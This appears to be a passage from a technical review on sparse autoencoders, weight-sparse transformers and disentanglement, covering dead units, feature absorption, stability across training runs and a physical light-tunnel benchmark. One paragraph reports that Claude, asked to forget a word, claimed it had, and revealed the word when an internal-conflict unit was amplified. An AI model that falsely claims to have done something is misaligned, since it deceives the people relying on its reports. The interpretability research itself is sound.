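TopK let Gao and colleagues train on reconstruction error alone. At equal sparsity, their autoencoders reconstructed a language model's activations better than ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty. But TopK activates the same number of units for every input, so an image of a blank wall gets as many as an image of a crowded kitchen. JumpReLU lets the number vary, but its output jumps at the threshold, so learning the threshold requires an approximate gradient, as L0 does.

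*SPARLING* (Gupta, Bastani and Solar-Lezama, 2023) sets the threshold from recent activations instead of learning it by gradient. In one task, a network receives a noisy image of three to six digits in a rough circle and has to output the digits in order. The labels don't show where the digits are. The network's middle layer has 100,000 positions where a unit could be active, and a perfect digit detector would use 4.5 of them on average. The layer subtracts the threshold from every value and sets negative results to zero. The threshold adjusts so that only the desired share of activations exceed it. If the network multiplied its activations by 100, the threshold would rise a hundredfold too. Each unit depends on only a 17-by-17 window of the 100-by-100 image, so it can't store digits from elsewhere.

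When training began at the final sparsity, the network got stuck because it received too little signal to learn from. Gupta and colleagues therefore began with more active units and cut the allowed share of active units by a quarter whenever accuracy reached a target. About 32 such cuts reduce the share ten-thousandfold. The finished networks located the digits with average errors below 10%. Networks with only two or three times too many active units often confused different digits much more.

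The sparse networks gave less accurate final answers than a network without the limit. To find out why, Gupta and colleagues froze the digit detector, removed the limit and retrained the rest of the network. This closed most of the gap, so the detector had kept the necessary information, and the accuracy loss came mainly from forcing each position to be on or off.

### Dead units

Under TopK, a unit outside the k largest has no effect on the output, so it receives no gradient. If this happens for every input, the unit may never become active again. A ReLU unit gets stuck in the same way if a strong L1 penalty pushes it below zero for every input.

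Without countermeasures, up to 90% of the units were dead in some of Gao and colleagues' autoencoders. Two changes reduced the share to 7% in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million units. They initialized the encoder's weights as the transpose of the decoder's, so that each unit starts out responding to the direction it writes. They also added an auxiliary loss that trains the dead units to reconstruct what the live ones missed, which gives the dead units a gradient again. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) still uses this loss.

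Stronger sparsity slows the revival of dead units. *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model* (2025) applied the auxiliary loss to autoencoders trained on a weather model. Those with fewer active units took much longer to revive their dead ones, and some never revived them all.

### Does sparsity itself kill the units?

Roy, Misra and Singh (2026) argue in *Fundamental Limits of Neural Network Sparsification* that extreme sparsity makes such a collapse unavoidable. They trained a VAE with ten latent coordinates on dSprites and Shapes3D, and attached a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 units to the image encoder's internal features. Over 50 passes through the data, they cut the number of active units from 500 to 50. In a second version, they replaced TopK with an L1 penalty that grew during training. They called a unit dead if it was active for fewer than one in a thousand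 inputs. The table gives averages over three runs.

| Dataset | Dead with TopK | Dead with L1 | MIG with TopK | MIG with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | 34.4% | 41.7% | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| Shapes3D | 62.7% | 90.6% | 0.18 | 0.17 |

With 500 active units, only 1.2% of units were dead on dSprites and 4.8% on Shapes3D. Another 100 passes at the final TopK sparsity revived almost none of them. The reconstruction error stayed level throughout, and the MIG changed little, falling gradually on Shapes3D.

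The dead units don't affect the MIG because they are in a separate dictionary, and the MIG describes the VAE's ten coordinates. This is a simpler explanation for the stable MIG, which Roy and colleagues treat as a paradox. A builder who uses a sparse autoencoder should therefore count its dead units directly.

The dead units may also have been surplus. The factors of dSprites have 113 possible values in total and those of Shapes3D have 57, so a dictionary with one unit per value would need far fewer than 8,192. Even the worst case, L1 on Shapes3D, left about 770 live units. The internal features may need more than one unit per value, because the same shape looks different in different places, but dead units are a loss only if the live ones fail to cover something. The paper's count of units that specialise in one factor could have shown whether they do, but its tables give two different figures,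 1,188 and 328, for TopK on dSprites with 50 active units.

The claim of a fundamental limit goes well beyond this evidence. Roy and colleagues used two toy datasets and one architecture, as they acknowledge. They replaced dead units only when more than half were dead, and on dSprites fewer than half were dead at the end. They also did not use the auxiliary loss that worked for Gao and colleagues. The L1 models were sparser than the TopK models, so the comparison doesn't show which method kills more units at equal sparsity. They report that better revival methods had changed their earlier figures, which suggests that the training procedure matters a great deal.

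A small language model gives evidence against the limit. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a five-layer model on children's stories, with 8,192 neurons in each layer's main block, only eight of which could be active at a time. Every 1,000 steps, they restarted neurons that almost never fired. At the end of training, only 3.5% of neurons were dead. When they doubled the width and kept eight active neurons, the share rose to 22.9%, so the pressure on units is real, but its strength depends on the design.

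The two percentages are not directly comparable. Korznikov and colleagues counted a neuron as dead if it fired less than once in a million opportunities. The average neuron in their model fires about once in 1,024, so the threshold of one in a thousand would class many working neurons as dead. People and other models could understand the model's neurons, which is a better sign that it was healthy. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron, then used it to predict which new text would activate the neuron. Its predictions were right 87% of the time, compared with 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

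A wider layer can make up for the lost accuracy. Korznikov and colleagues estimate from 35 models that a layer must be about 2.3 times as wide to keep the same loss when the number of active neurons drops from 64 to eight. The estimate covers only small models trained on simple stories.

### Weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, released in November 2025 and published at ICML 2026, enforces sparsity on the weights instead. The models resemble GPT-2 and learn to predict Python code. After every training update, the method sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models. A removed weight can return if a later update makes it large enough.

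The limit on nonzero weights initially allows every weight and usually tightens over the first half of training. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights, which reduces the number of dead neurons but may also keep useless ones alive. A mild limit on activations also leaves about one in four nonzero.

To measure how simple the models were, the researchers wrote 20 small tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of nodes, or circuit, that could do it while every other node was fixed at its average value. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits from dense models with the same overall loss. Deleting a circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task, so the model depended on those nodes.

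Making a model of fixed size sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Enlarging the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. The main obstacle is that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times more computation than dense models of similar ability. This is partly because of how graphics chips work. An Nvidia H100 multiplies dense blocks of numbers about 16 times faster than it does other arithmetic, and it is hard to reach that speed with scattered nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review, still lists reducing this computation and keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights as open problems.

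A unit can carry information in its magnitude even when its weights are sparse. One circuit stores the average number of open brackets in a single channel and uses it to decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A longer list dilutes this average, and the researchers used that to make the full model fail on long nested lists. The channel stores one factor with several levels, so it is not packing, but a reader who only noted whether it was active would miss how it works.

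The researchers also tested this more widely by allowing every node in a circuit only two values. Many circuits still worked, but at a fixed model size, those in models with fewer nonzero weights generally did worse under this restriction. The results were very noisy, but they are consistent with the concern that a tighter limit on the number of nonzero weights pushes information into magnitudes.

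### Checking the circuits and lowering the cost

A small circuit can do a task without showing how the full model does it. The 2026 LessWrong post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* repeated the experiment on three language tasks and found smaller circuits in sparse models on two of them, with a weaker result on the third. It then tried a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this rule. The real task of choosing "he" or "she" took about ten nodes.

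Another test used sentences with two people, where the right pronoun depends on the first name. The circuit search used only examples in which the two had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by using the second name and choosing the opposite pronoun. Many of the circuits did that and failed when both people had the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of those same-gender sentences, so it must have used a different rule.

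The post attributes the problem to the search for circuits, not to the sparse training. Setting removed nodes to zero instead of to their average also gave smaller but perhaps less faithful circuits. A builder can guard against both failures by running the search on a nonsense task and by testing each circuit on cases where the intended rule and its shortcuts give different answers.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* studies weights without choosing a task. It removes one weight at a time, has a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and tests the rule on new text. The rules held up reliably for 15% and 9.6% of the nonzero weights sampled from two sparse models, compared with 1.5% and 0.4% in two dense ones. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable rule.

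OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) suggests reducing the expense by training sparse models more efficiently or by extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models. The original paper took a first step toward extraction by training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with learned maps between their activations. Changing the sparse model's channel for quotation mark type then changed which mark the dense model predicted.

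*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces each weight matrix W of a trained model with a product AB of two sparse matrices, so that each intermediate unit connects a few inputs to a few outputs. The method chooses A and B to reproduce the layer's outputs on sample text, which fits the limited number of nonzero weights to the activations that actually occur.

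When they did this for all 48 attention and main-block matrices of GPT-2 Small, the small errors added up to a loss of 3.90. They then kept the zeros fixed and retrained only the nonzero values, which lowered the loss to 3.44. A model of the same size trained to be sparse from the start reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, less than 1% of the 2.9 billion used for sparse training. The two models' circuits were about equally compact on two of four tasks. On the other two, removing the circuits affected the converted model but had almost no effect on the model trained to be sparse.

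The comparison used models in which about a third of the weights were nonzero, whereas in OpenAI's sparsest models only one in a thousand are. Yan and colleagues also found that some of their units interact, and they warn against assuming that each unit has a single meaning.

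## Extracting sparse factors from a trained language model

Most of the methods so far train a new model to have sparse factors. Another option is to look for such factors inside an existing language model. The observation x is then the model's activations at one layer, the hundreds or thousands of numbers it computes there for each token (a word or piece of a word). The hypothesis is still that latent factors generate x and that only a few of them are active for any one input. In an example from *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025), the activations for "Canada" might be the sum of one direction for "country", one for "North America", one for "starts with C" and one for "noun". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is designed to find such directions without labels.

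### More concepts than dimensions

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents each concept as a direction and adds up the directions of the concepts present. If this holds, the mixing function is a matrix. Undoing it is still hard, because a language model probably represents many more concepts than it has dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, the model stores these concepts in directions that are almost perpendicular. Many such directions can fit, since two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about 0.04.

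Superposition works only when few concepts are active at once. For example, three concepts can be represented in a plane by directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, measuring the activation along the three directions gives 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Replacing the negative values with zero recovers the correct strengths. If the first two concepts are active, each with strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the active concepts can still be identified, but their measured strengths are halved. If all three are active with strength 1, the directions cancel and every measurement is zero.

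*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) contrasts this with classical disentanglement, which generally assumes no more factors than dimensions. Under that assumption, an invertible matrix can unmix an entangled representation. With more factors than dimensions, no matrix can, because infinitely many codes produce the same activations. Recovering the factors then depends on the sparsest code being the right one.

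### The equations

An SAE has one encoder direction eᵢ and one decoder direction dᵢ for each unit i. It computes

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

x̂ = b′ + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

where fᵢ(x) is the activity of unit i, x̂ is the reconstruction, and bᵢ and b′ are learned constants. The decoder directions together form the dictionary. Templeton and colleagues trained theirs to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

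The second term is an L1 penalty that includes the length of dᵢ, so that training can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking the activations and lengthening dᵢ to compensate. Many later SAEs drop the penalty and use TopK instead.

Templeton and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on activations from the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model that Anthropic released in March 2024. Their largest SAE had 34 million units, about 65% of them dead. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. One unit responded to both mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text.

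The researchers also steered the model by fixing a unit's activity at a chosen value while the model ran, and some units affected its behaviour. When asked to forget a word, Claude normally said it had. When the researchers held a unit for internal conflict at twice its maximum activity, Claude gave the word and explained that it could not forget it.

They also warn that the loss is only a proxy for interpretability, and that nobody has a list of the true features to check against. In several cases, a lower loss does not lead to the right factors.

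### How absorption saves a unit

Some concepts imply others. Every occurrence of the word "short" is also an occurrence of a word that starts with S. Let p be the direction for the parent concept, "starts with S", and c the direction for the child, "short", and suppose they are perpendicular and have length 1. The activation for "snake" then contains p, and the activation for "short" contains p + c. (We can ignore the other concepts in both words.)

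An SAE can represent these with one unit for each concept, or it can give the second unit the direction p + c and switch the first unit off whenever the word is "short".

| | Directions p and c | Directions p and p + c |
|---|---|---|
| Active on "snake" | unit 1 | unit 1 |
| Active on "short" | units 1 and 2 | unit 2 |
| Reconstruction error | 0 | 0 |
| L1 penalty on "short" | 2λ | 1.41λ |

The second solution has the lower loss. The encoder can implement it simply by having unit 1 read p − c, which gives 1 on "snake" and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". Training can also reach this solution gradually. If unit 1 reads p − 0.5c and unit 2 writes c + 0.5p, the reconstruction is still perfect and the penalty on "short" is 1.62λ. Each further step toward the second solution lowers the penalty.

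Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) called this failure *feature absorption* in *A is for Absorption* and demonstrated it with four artificial features in 50 dimensions. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all four. They then let one feature, present in 5% of inputs, occur only alongside another, present in 25%. The SAE merged those two as in the table and still recovered the others. Merging reduces the pair's average number of active units from 0.30 to 0.25.

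The researchers found the same pattern in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B. One unit seemed to detect words that start with S, but it was inactive on "short", where a unit for that word was active instead. The "short" unit's direction was only about a fifth as aligned with "starts with S" as the main unit's, but the "short" unit was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount. Switching it off sharply reduced the model's preference for S as the word's first letter. Switching it off had little effect after they removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

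Absorption appeared in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. A person who looked at the inputs that most activate the S unit would see only correct examples, because the errors are inputs on which it doesn't activate. This is particularly worrying for a unit meant to detect deception or bias, because the cases it misses may be the ones that matter.

Feature splitting is a milder problem than absorption. A small SAE may have one unit for mathematics where a larger one has separate units for algebra and geometry. In one Gemma Scope SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one unit for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". A classifier for the letter improved significantly when it could use both. A sparse predictor then needs two weights instead of one, but a reader can find and understand both units. With absorption,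 the predictor also needs a weight for every word whose unit activates in place of the parent unit, and these exceptions have no obvious pattern.

### The wrong number of active units

Even without a hierarchy, an SAE can learn the wrong directions if its limit on active units is too tight. Suppose only one unit can be active, and 60% of the inputs that contain concept a also contain concept b. A unit with direction a leaves a squared error of 1 when b is present, for an average of 0.6. If its direction is a + 0.6b, the error is 0.16 when b is present and 0.36 when it is absent, for an average of 0.24. The mixed direction has a lower error because it includes the average amount of b in inputs that contain a.

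Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested how an SAE's L0 affects the features it learns, using artificial data with 50 correlated features, of which 11 were active on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 learned the true features. An SAE with an L0 of 5 mixed correlated features together in every unit. Its squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of a dictionary of the true features under the same limit. They also prove that when the L0 is too low, the true dictionary is not a local minimum, so training that started there would move away from it.

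Features that rarely occur together cause a similar problem with the opposite sign. A unit for French poetry might acquire a negative component of "Harry Potter" because the two seldom appear in the same text. Almost every pair of concepts in language is unrelated in this way, so a unit could acquire many such components.

An L0 of 18 also produced mixed features, but many units stayed correct. Training can also undo the effects of a high L0 limit more easily than those of a low one. The SAE recovered the true features when the limit started at 20 and fell to 11 during training, but many units stayed wrong when it started at 2 and rose to 11.

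Researchers commonly compare SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the lower curve. In these experiments, the true dictionary would fail that test at every L0 below 11. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest measuring how much the decoder directions overlap instead, since directions that share components of the same features point in similar ways. In their artificial data, the average absolute cosine between pairs of directions was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B, the L0 chosen this way also gave the best results when a classifier detected concepts from a few units. They conclude that most SAEs in common use have an L0 that is too low. But the evidence from Gemma is indirect, because nobody knows how many concepts are active in a language model.

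### Different runs, different features

If the data and the training method determined the features, two SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two SAEs with about 32,000 units each on a layer of the small language model Pythia-160M, using the same text in the same order. They then paired the units one to one to maximize total similarity, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They counted a unit as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

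Only 42% of the units were shared, and 30% for SAEs with 131,000 units on the larger Llama 3 8B. About 35% of the units in a Pythia SAE had no match in any of eight others, so training more SAEs did not quickly exhaust the features. Longer training increased the overlap, while more units reduced it. TopK SAEs reconstruct better than SAEs with an L1 penalty but were less stable, even at similar sparsity.

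Many of the unmatched units were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and a written description of it predicted its activity well. A convincing description is therefore not evidence that another run would find the same unit. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating the features as a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of everything the model uses.

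Training SAEs on more data helps, but ordinary benchmarks don't show how much is enough. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on small samples with reference SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, the share of features that closely matched the reference rose from 2% with 5 million tokens to 29% with 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million, and several other scores barely changed. A language model's descriptions of the features sometimes predicted their activity on new text better for SAEs trained on less data.

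The differences between runs may be less arbitrary than they look from these percentages. According to Ghosh and colleagues, later work by Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction and lie in small groups of dimensions that recur between runs. If so, different runs find the same subspace but different axes within it, which is the rotation problem of classical disentanglement on a smaller scale.

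### Why a stable dictionary is not enough

Suppose that two runs did learn the same dictionary. They could still describe the same input with different units. Take four directions in three dimensions:

- d₁ = (1, 0, 0)
- d₂ = (0, 1, 0)
- d₃ = (0.5, 0.5, 0.71)
- d₄ = (0.5, 0.5, −0.71)

The activation (1, 1, 0) equals both d₁ + d₂ and d₃ + d₄. One encoder could use d₁ and d₂, while another uses d₃ and d₄. Both would reconstruct the activation exactly with two active units, but a reader would get two unrelated explanations of the same input.

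In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that, for some dictionaries, every encoder has an alternative that reconstructs equally well but activates different units on a nonzero share of the inputs. They therefore measure the codes' stability separately from the dictionary's.

A condition from the older field of compressed sensing, the restricted isometry property, rules out such collisions. With D as the matrix of decoder directions and z as a sparse code, it requires

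(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some δ below 1. If two codes produced the same activation, D would turn their difference into zero, and the left-hand inequality would then force the difference itself to be zero. In the example, the difference is (1, 1, −1, −1), which has a squared length of 4 but produces an output of length 0. The condition therefore fails.

The condition is strict because it must hold for every combination of units that the difference of two codes could involve. With 4,096 units and 40 active at a time, there are roughly 10¹⁷⁰ sets of 80 units. Nelson and colleagues use a weaker, approximate version that needs to hold only for the units active in pairs of inputs that actually occur. They prove that if two SAEs meet this condition and reconstruct well, and the data is varied enough, their dictionaries and codes must nearly agree, up to the order and sign of the units.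 The requirement for varied data rules out two units that are always active together. The proof guarantees only that runs agree with each other, not that they recover the model's true concepts.

They made three changes to a TopK SAE:

1. Units can have negative activity. Ordinary SAEs often spend two units on opposite directions.
2. A penalty discourages overlap between the directions of units that are likely to be active together, to bring the dictionary closer to the condition.
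3. The encoder works in five steps, so that it can correct its first guess about which units should be active. A single linear layer may be too simple to find the best sparse code.

The table shows how much the sets of active units overlapped between runs. A score of 1 means both runs used the same units, and 0 means they shared none. Each row adds one change to the row above. DINOv2 is an image model.

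| SAE | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Negative activity allowed | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Overlap penalty | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Five-step encoder | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.36 |

With 40 active units, a score of 0.40 means that two runs share about 23 of them, and 0.63 means about 31. The matched directions of the TopK dictionaries on Pythia had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, so the dictionaries looked considerably more stable than the codes.

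The near-perfect score on artificial data doesn't carry over to real models. Part of the gain on artificial data came from the test's design, since its factors could be negative and an ordinary TopK SAE cannot represent a factor's positive and negative values with the same unit. On Pythia, the five-step encoder had the lowest reconstruction error of the four SAEs but the least stable codes. Nelson and colleagues suspect that optimization is the remaining obstacle, because the theorem assumes solutions that training may not reach. Stability also brought no clear practical benefit. The ordinary TopK SAE was slightly better at detecting known concepts and better at removing false correlations from a classifier, while the five-step version disturbed the language model's predictions least.

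### What a low loss cannot establish

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, gives a general reason for these failures. As with autoencoders for images, the decoder can undo any invertible change to the code, so a remixed code reconstructs the activations just as well. For example, a code that blends speech and music in two units could work as well as one that gives each its own unit.

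Rotating a sparse code usually makes more units active, so sparsity excludes many such blends, but not all of them. The four directions above allow two equally sparse codes, and absorption gives a wrong code that is sparser than the right one. Joshi and colleagues therefore call low reconstruction error and sparsity necessary but not sufficient for identifying a concept.

With absorption or a tight L0 limit, the right dictionary has a higher loss than the wrong one, which suggests that the lowest possible loss is not even a necessary sign of success.

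To close the gap, they recommend data in which the concepts vary separately. Their main example is the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in an unknown set of concepts. If the pairs are varied enough, it provably recovers the concepts that change, up to order and scale, but it can't separate sentiment from topic if the two change together in every pair. Sparse multi-task learning has the same limit when two factors always matter to the same tasks.

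Joshi and colleagues also distinguish which claims different tests can support. If a written description predicts when a unit is active, that shows the unit is associated with a concept. Steering can show that changing the unit changes the output, but not that the model normally uses the unit for that concept. They examined 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that readers could interpret about half as stronger than the evidence supported.

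How precisely the factors must be identified depends on what they are used for. A classifier that can use every coordinate works equally well on any invertible linear mixture of the factors. Steering may need only a group of units that covers the concept and nothing else. Editing one piece of knowledge requires a separate coordinate for it, so unstable axes within a stable subspace are a problem for editing but perhaps not for steering.

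### Steering one concept at a time

In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested whether units that look separate can control concepts separately. They generated English sentences from a grammar with four known concepts: active or passive voice, present or past tense, sentiment, and subject area. They could also make two concepts correlated in the training data by choosing which sentences to include. They then trained several kinds of SAE on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

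The SAEs did well by the usual scores. Most units responded to only one concept, and together the units contained nearly all the information about each one. The SAEs were weakest on completeness, because each concept was spread over many units. A classifier needed at least ten of them before adding more made little difference.

For the steering test, they chose the unit with the largest estimated influence on each concept and set that unit to five times its maximum activity. Classifiers on the model's last layer measured the change in evidence for every concept. Selectivity is the change for the intended concept divided by the sum of the changes for the others. Independence is the effect of a concept's own unit on that concept divided by the sum of the other units' effects on it. The table gives average scores for SAEs trained on nearly uncorrelated concepts.

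| SAE | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| TopK | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Sparse shift | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.22 |

A selectivity of 0.25 means that the side effects add up to four times the intended effect. They are spread over seven to nine values of the other concepts, so each is on average about half as large as the intended effect. A few units scored above 1, so selective control was possible for some concepts. Raising the correlation between two concepts to 0.9 in the training data did not change the overall pattern.

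The classifiers probably do not cause the interference. On ordinary sentences, each classifier was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, which also means the language models represented the four concepts separately.

Mueller and colleagues then steered with two units at once. The combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² between 0.93 and 1.00. They call such units disjoint, because neither changes what the other does. Disjoint units can still have side effects. If the sentiment unit raises the evidence for positive sentiment by 2 and for science by 1, and the science unit raises the evidence for science by 2, then using both raises the evidence for science by 3. The effects add exactly, even though the sentiment unit also affects the subject. A builder could therefore in principle cancel a known side effect by adjusting another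 unit.

The sentences were simple and covered only four concepts, so the averages may not hold for ordinary text. But the result shows that a high disentanglement score doesn't guarantee that concepts can be controlled separately, even in a case that should have been easy.

### The case that real features exist

Two theories from October 2026 are more favourable to SAEs. Zhou and Klindt consider a network that learns to predict labels that depend on a compressed mixture of sparse factors. If no two sparse codes give the same mixture, a perfectly trained network with enough units keeps the codes distinguishable. Sparse coding can then recover every factor, even if there are more factors than units. If the network has fewer units than it needs to predict the labels, its best representation is generally nonlinear, and a dictionary of fixed directions would not be enough.

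In their simulations, a method that had access to the true factors while fitting could recover nearly all of them from the compressed representation. Dictionary learning without that access reached a mean correlation coefficient of about 0.86 when one factor was active per input, and clearly less when more were active. The compressed representation therefore kept the information, and the weak step was finding the dictionary. The SAEs described above have between 40 and 300 active units per token, which may make that step harder. Zhou and Klindt think the largest gap in their theory is that nobody knows whether real data come from a sparse process.

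Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that such a process exists and derive predictions from it. Suppose that M features can describe every activation exactly, with at most K active at a time, and that every combination of K features occurs. They prove that no other dictionary can do the same with fewer active features. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K active features for some inputs.

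In one of their examples, someone who often sees a tree beside a sidewalk could save space by inventing the word "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree alone, they would have to say "sidewalktree" and then subtract the sidewalk. Separate words are better once the situations are varied enough.

Real SAEs are too small to contain every feature. Peng and colleagues prove that a small SAE with suitable sparsity should still find the most common ones, and that a larger SAE should find those and more. An SAE should find a feature if it occurs often compared with the combined frequency of all the features that don't fit. They tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors for search and comparison, using SAEs with between 512 and 131,072 units.

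- Features should persist as SAEs grow. About 70% of the directions in SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in each of the five larger sizes.
- SAEs trained on different data should share features. Between 26% and 59% of directions matched, compared with at most 15% for PCA.
- Large SAEs should find both parents and children. On average, recovery of word beginnings, places and species was best at the two largest sizes, at every level of the hierarchy.

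The third result is directly relevant to splitting. In one case, a unit for texts beginning with "a" became less accurate as the SAE grew, then more accurate again at the largest sizes. The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use more active units. This agrees with Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's finding that an L0 below the true value produces wrong features.

These results conflict less with the instability between runs than they first seem to. Paulo and Belrose required the encoder and decoder to agree on each match, while the 70% figure is based on decoder directions alone. The theory also predicts agreement only on common features, and large SAEs contain many rare ones. However, persistence does not prove correctness, because a systematic error could recur at every size.

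The disagreement about absorption depends partly on how strongly the features are active. In the absorbed solution, the activity of the "starts with S" unit on "short" has to equal the strength of the parent minus that of the child. If the child is sometimes stronger, the unit would need a negative activity, which it can't have, so the reconstruction is worse. Peng and colleagues allow children to be stronger than their parents, so their theory rules out this solution. In the artificial data of Chanin and colleagues, parent and child always had equal strength. Measuring relative strengths in real models would help settle which case is more typical, although absorption in hundreds of real SAEs suggests that it is often advantageous at the sizes people use.

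### Comparison with simple baselines

If the concept is already known, a researcher can label some examples and train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations directly. As of late 2026, the evidence favours probes over SAEs for known concepts. The probe clearly beat every SAE in the experiments of Mueller and colleagues, who advise using supervised methods in this case. They also report that earlier benchmarks, which considered one concept at a time, generally found SAEs worse than both probes and steering with the average difference between two sets of activations. None of the Gemma Scope SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested had units that matched the probes on first letters.

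SAEs may find better directions than subtracting the average activations of negative examples from those of positive ones when there are only one or a few examples. Templeton and colleagues tried this subtraction on the examples they had used to find certain SAE units. They could not interpret any of the resulting directions, and most failed to steer Claude as expected, even where the SAE unit succeeded. But they tested only a few concepts and say it remains to be seen whether SAEs have an advantage in practice.

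The stronger argument for SAEs is that they can find concepts nobody thought to label. Templeton and colleagues did not expect a unit for internal conflict to matter when Claude falsely said it had forgotten a word, so they would have had no reason to train a probe for it. A builder can use an SAE to find candidate concepts, then collect labelled examples of the useful ones and train probes to detect them more reliably.

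## Testing the factors on a real system and with people

Most of the successful recoveries described so far used data generated by a program, because the person who writes the program knows the true factors. That person has usually also designed the method, and writes the program to satisfy the method's assumptions. If a theorem requires each action to shift a single factor, for example, the program is written that way. A high score on such data is evidence that the proof is sound and the code works, but only weak evidence that the method will work on data from a warehouse camera, where the assumptions may not hold.

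In a typical example, *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) starts with a standard set of rendered objects before turning to cells. It makes the scenes change over time according to rules that match the assumptions of its own theory. The learned coordinates then predict two groups of true factors with R² values of 0.959 and 0.998.

Real photographs have the opposite problem, since nobody has a list of the factors behind them. *CausalVerse* (2025) provides detailed simulated scenes with a full record of their causes to help narrow the gap, but a program still produces every image. Causal discovery, a neighbouring field that looks for causal links between measured variables, also still relies on toy datasets, according to Brouillard, Squires and colleagues (2025).

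### A light tunnel with known inputs

Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, used a physical device so simple that a general method should work on it. Their light tunnel is a long box with a lamp at one end and a camera behind two polarisers, filters that pass light vibrating in one direction. A computer sets five inputs, which are the true factors: the brightness of the lamp's red, green and blue LEDs, and the angle of each polariser. The outputs are the camera images and sensor readings of the light at three positions, the lamp's current, and the two polariser angles.

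The colours should be easy to recover, because pixel values rise roughly in proportion to the brightness of each LED until the camera is overexposed. The angles are harder to recover, because the polarisers dim the light according to the difference between their angles, by a factor of about cos²(θ₁ − θ₂). Angles of 10 and 40 degrees therefore dim the light as much as angles of 50 and 80 degrees. To tell these settings apart, a method has to use subtler traces, such as reflections from the polarisers' frames.

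The tunnel is also noisy. The lamp flickers 2,000 times a second, the sensors make small errors, and the polariser angles change the relative strength of these two kinds of noise. The same five inputs therefore give slightly different images each time. Adding random numbers to a noise-free image would not reproduce these differences.

Gamella and colleagues also built a simulated twin of the tunnel. It computes the sensor readings from physical formulas and the images with a small neural network, which they trained on 108,900 real images. The twin has no noise, so the same inputs always give the same outputs. If a method works on the twin and fails on the tunnel, the cause must be something the twin leaves out.

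A small network trained on 5,000 images labelled with the inputs predicted the inputs of new images with an R² of 0.976 on one dataset and 0.914 on another. This means that a failure to find the factors can't be explained by a lack of information in the images, but it doesn't show that a method without labels could find them.

### What three methods recovered

The contrastive method, by Buchholz and colleagues, compares batches of data. The researchers gave it one batch of 10,000 ordinary images and five more batches of 10,000, each with the average of one input shifted. The method assumes that the factors influence each other linearly, with Gaussian noise, and the researchers chose the inputs to fit this assumption. The method also assumes that the mixing function has no noise, which is false for the real tunnel.

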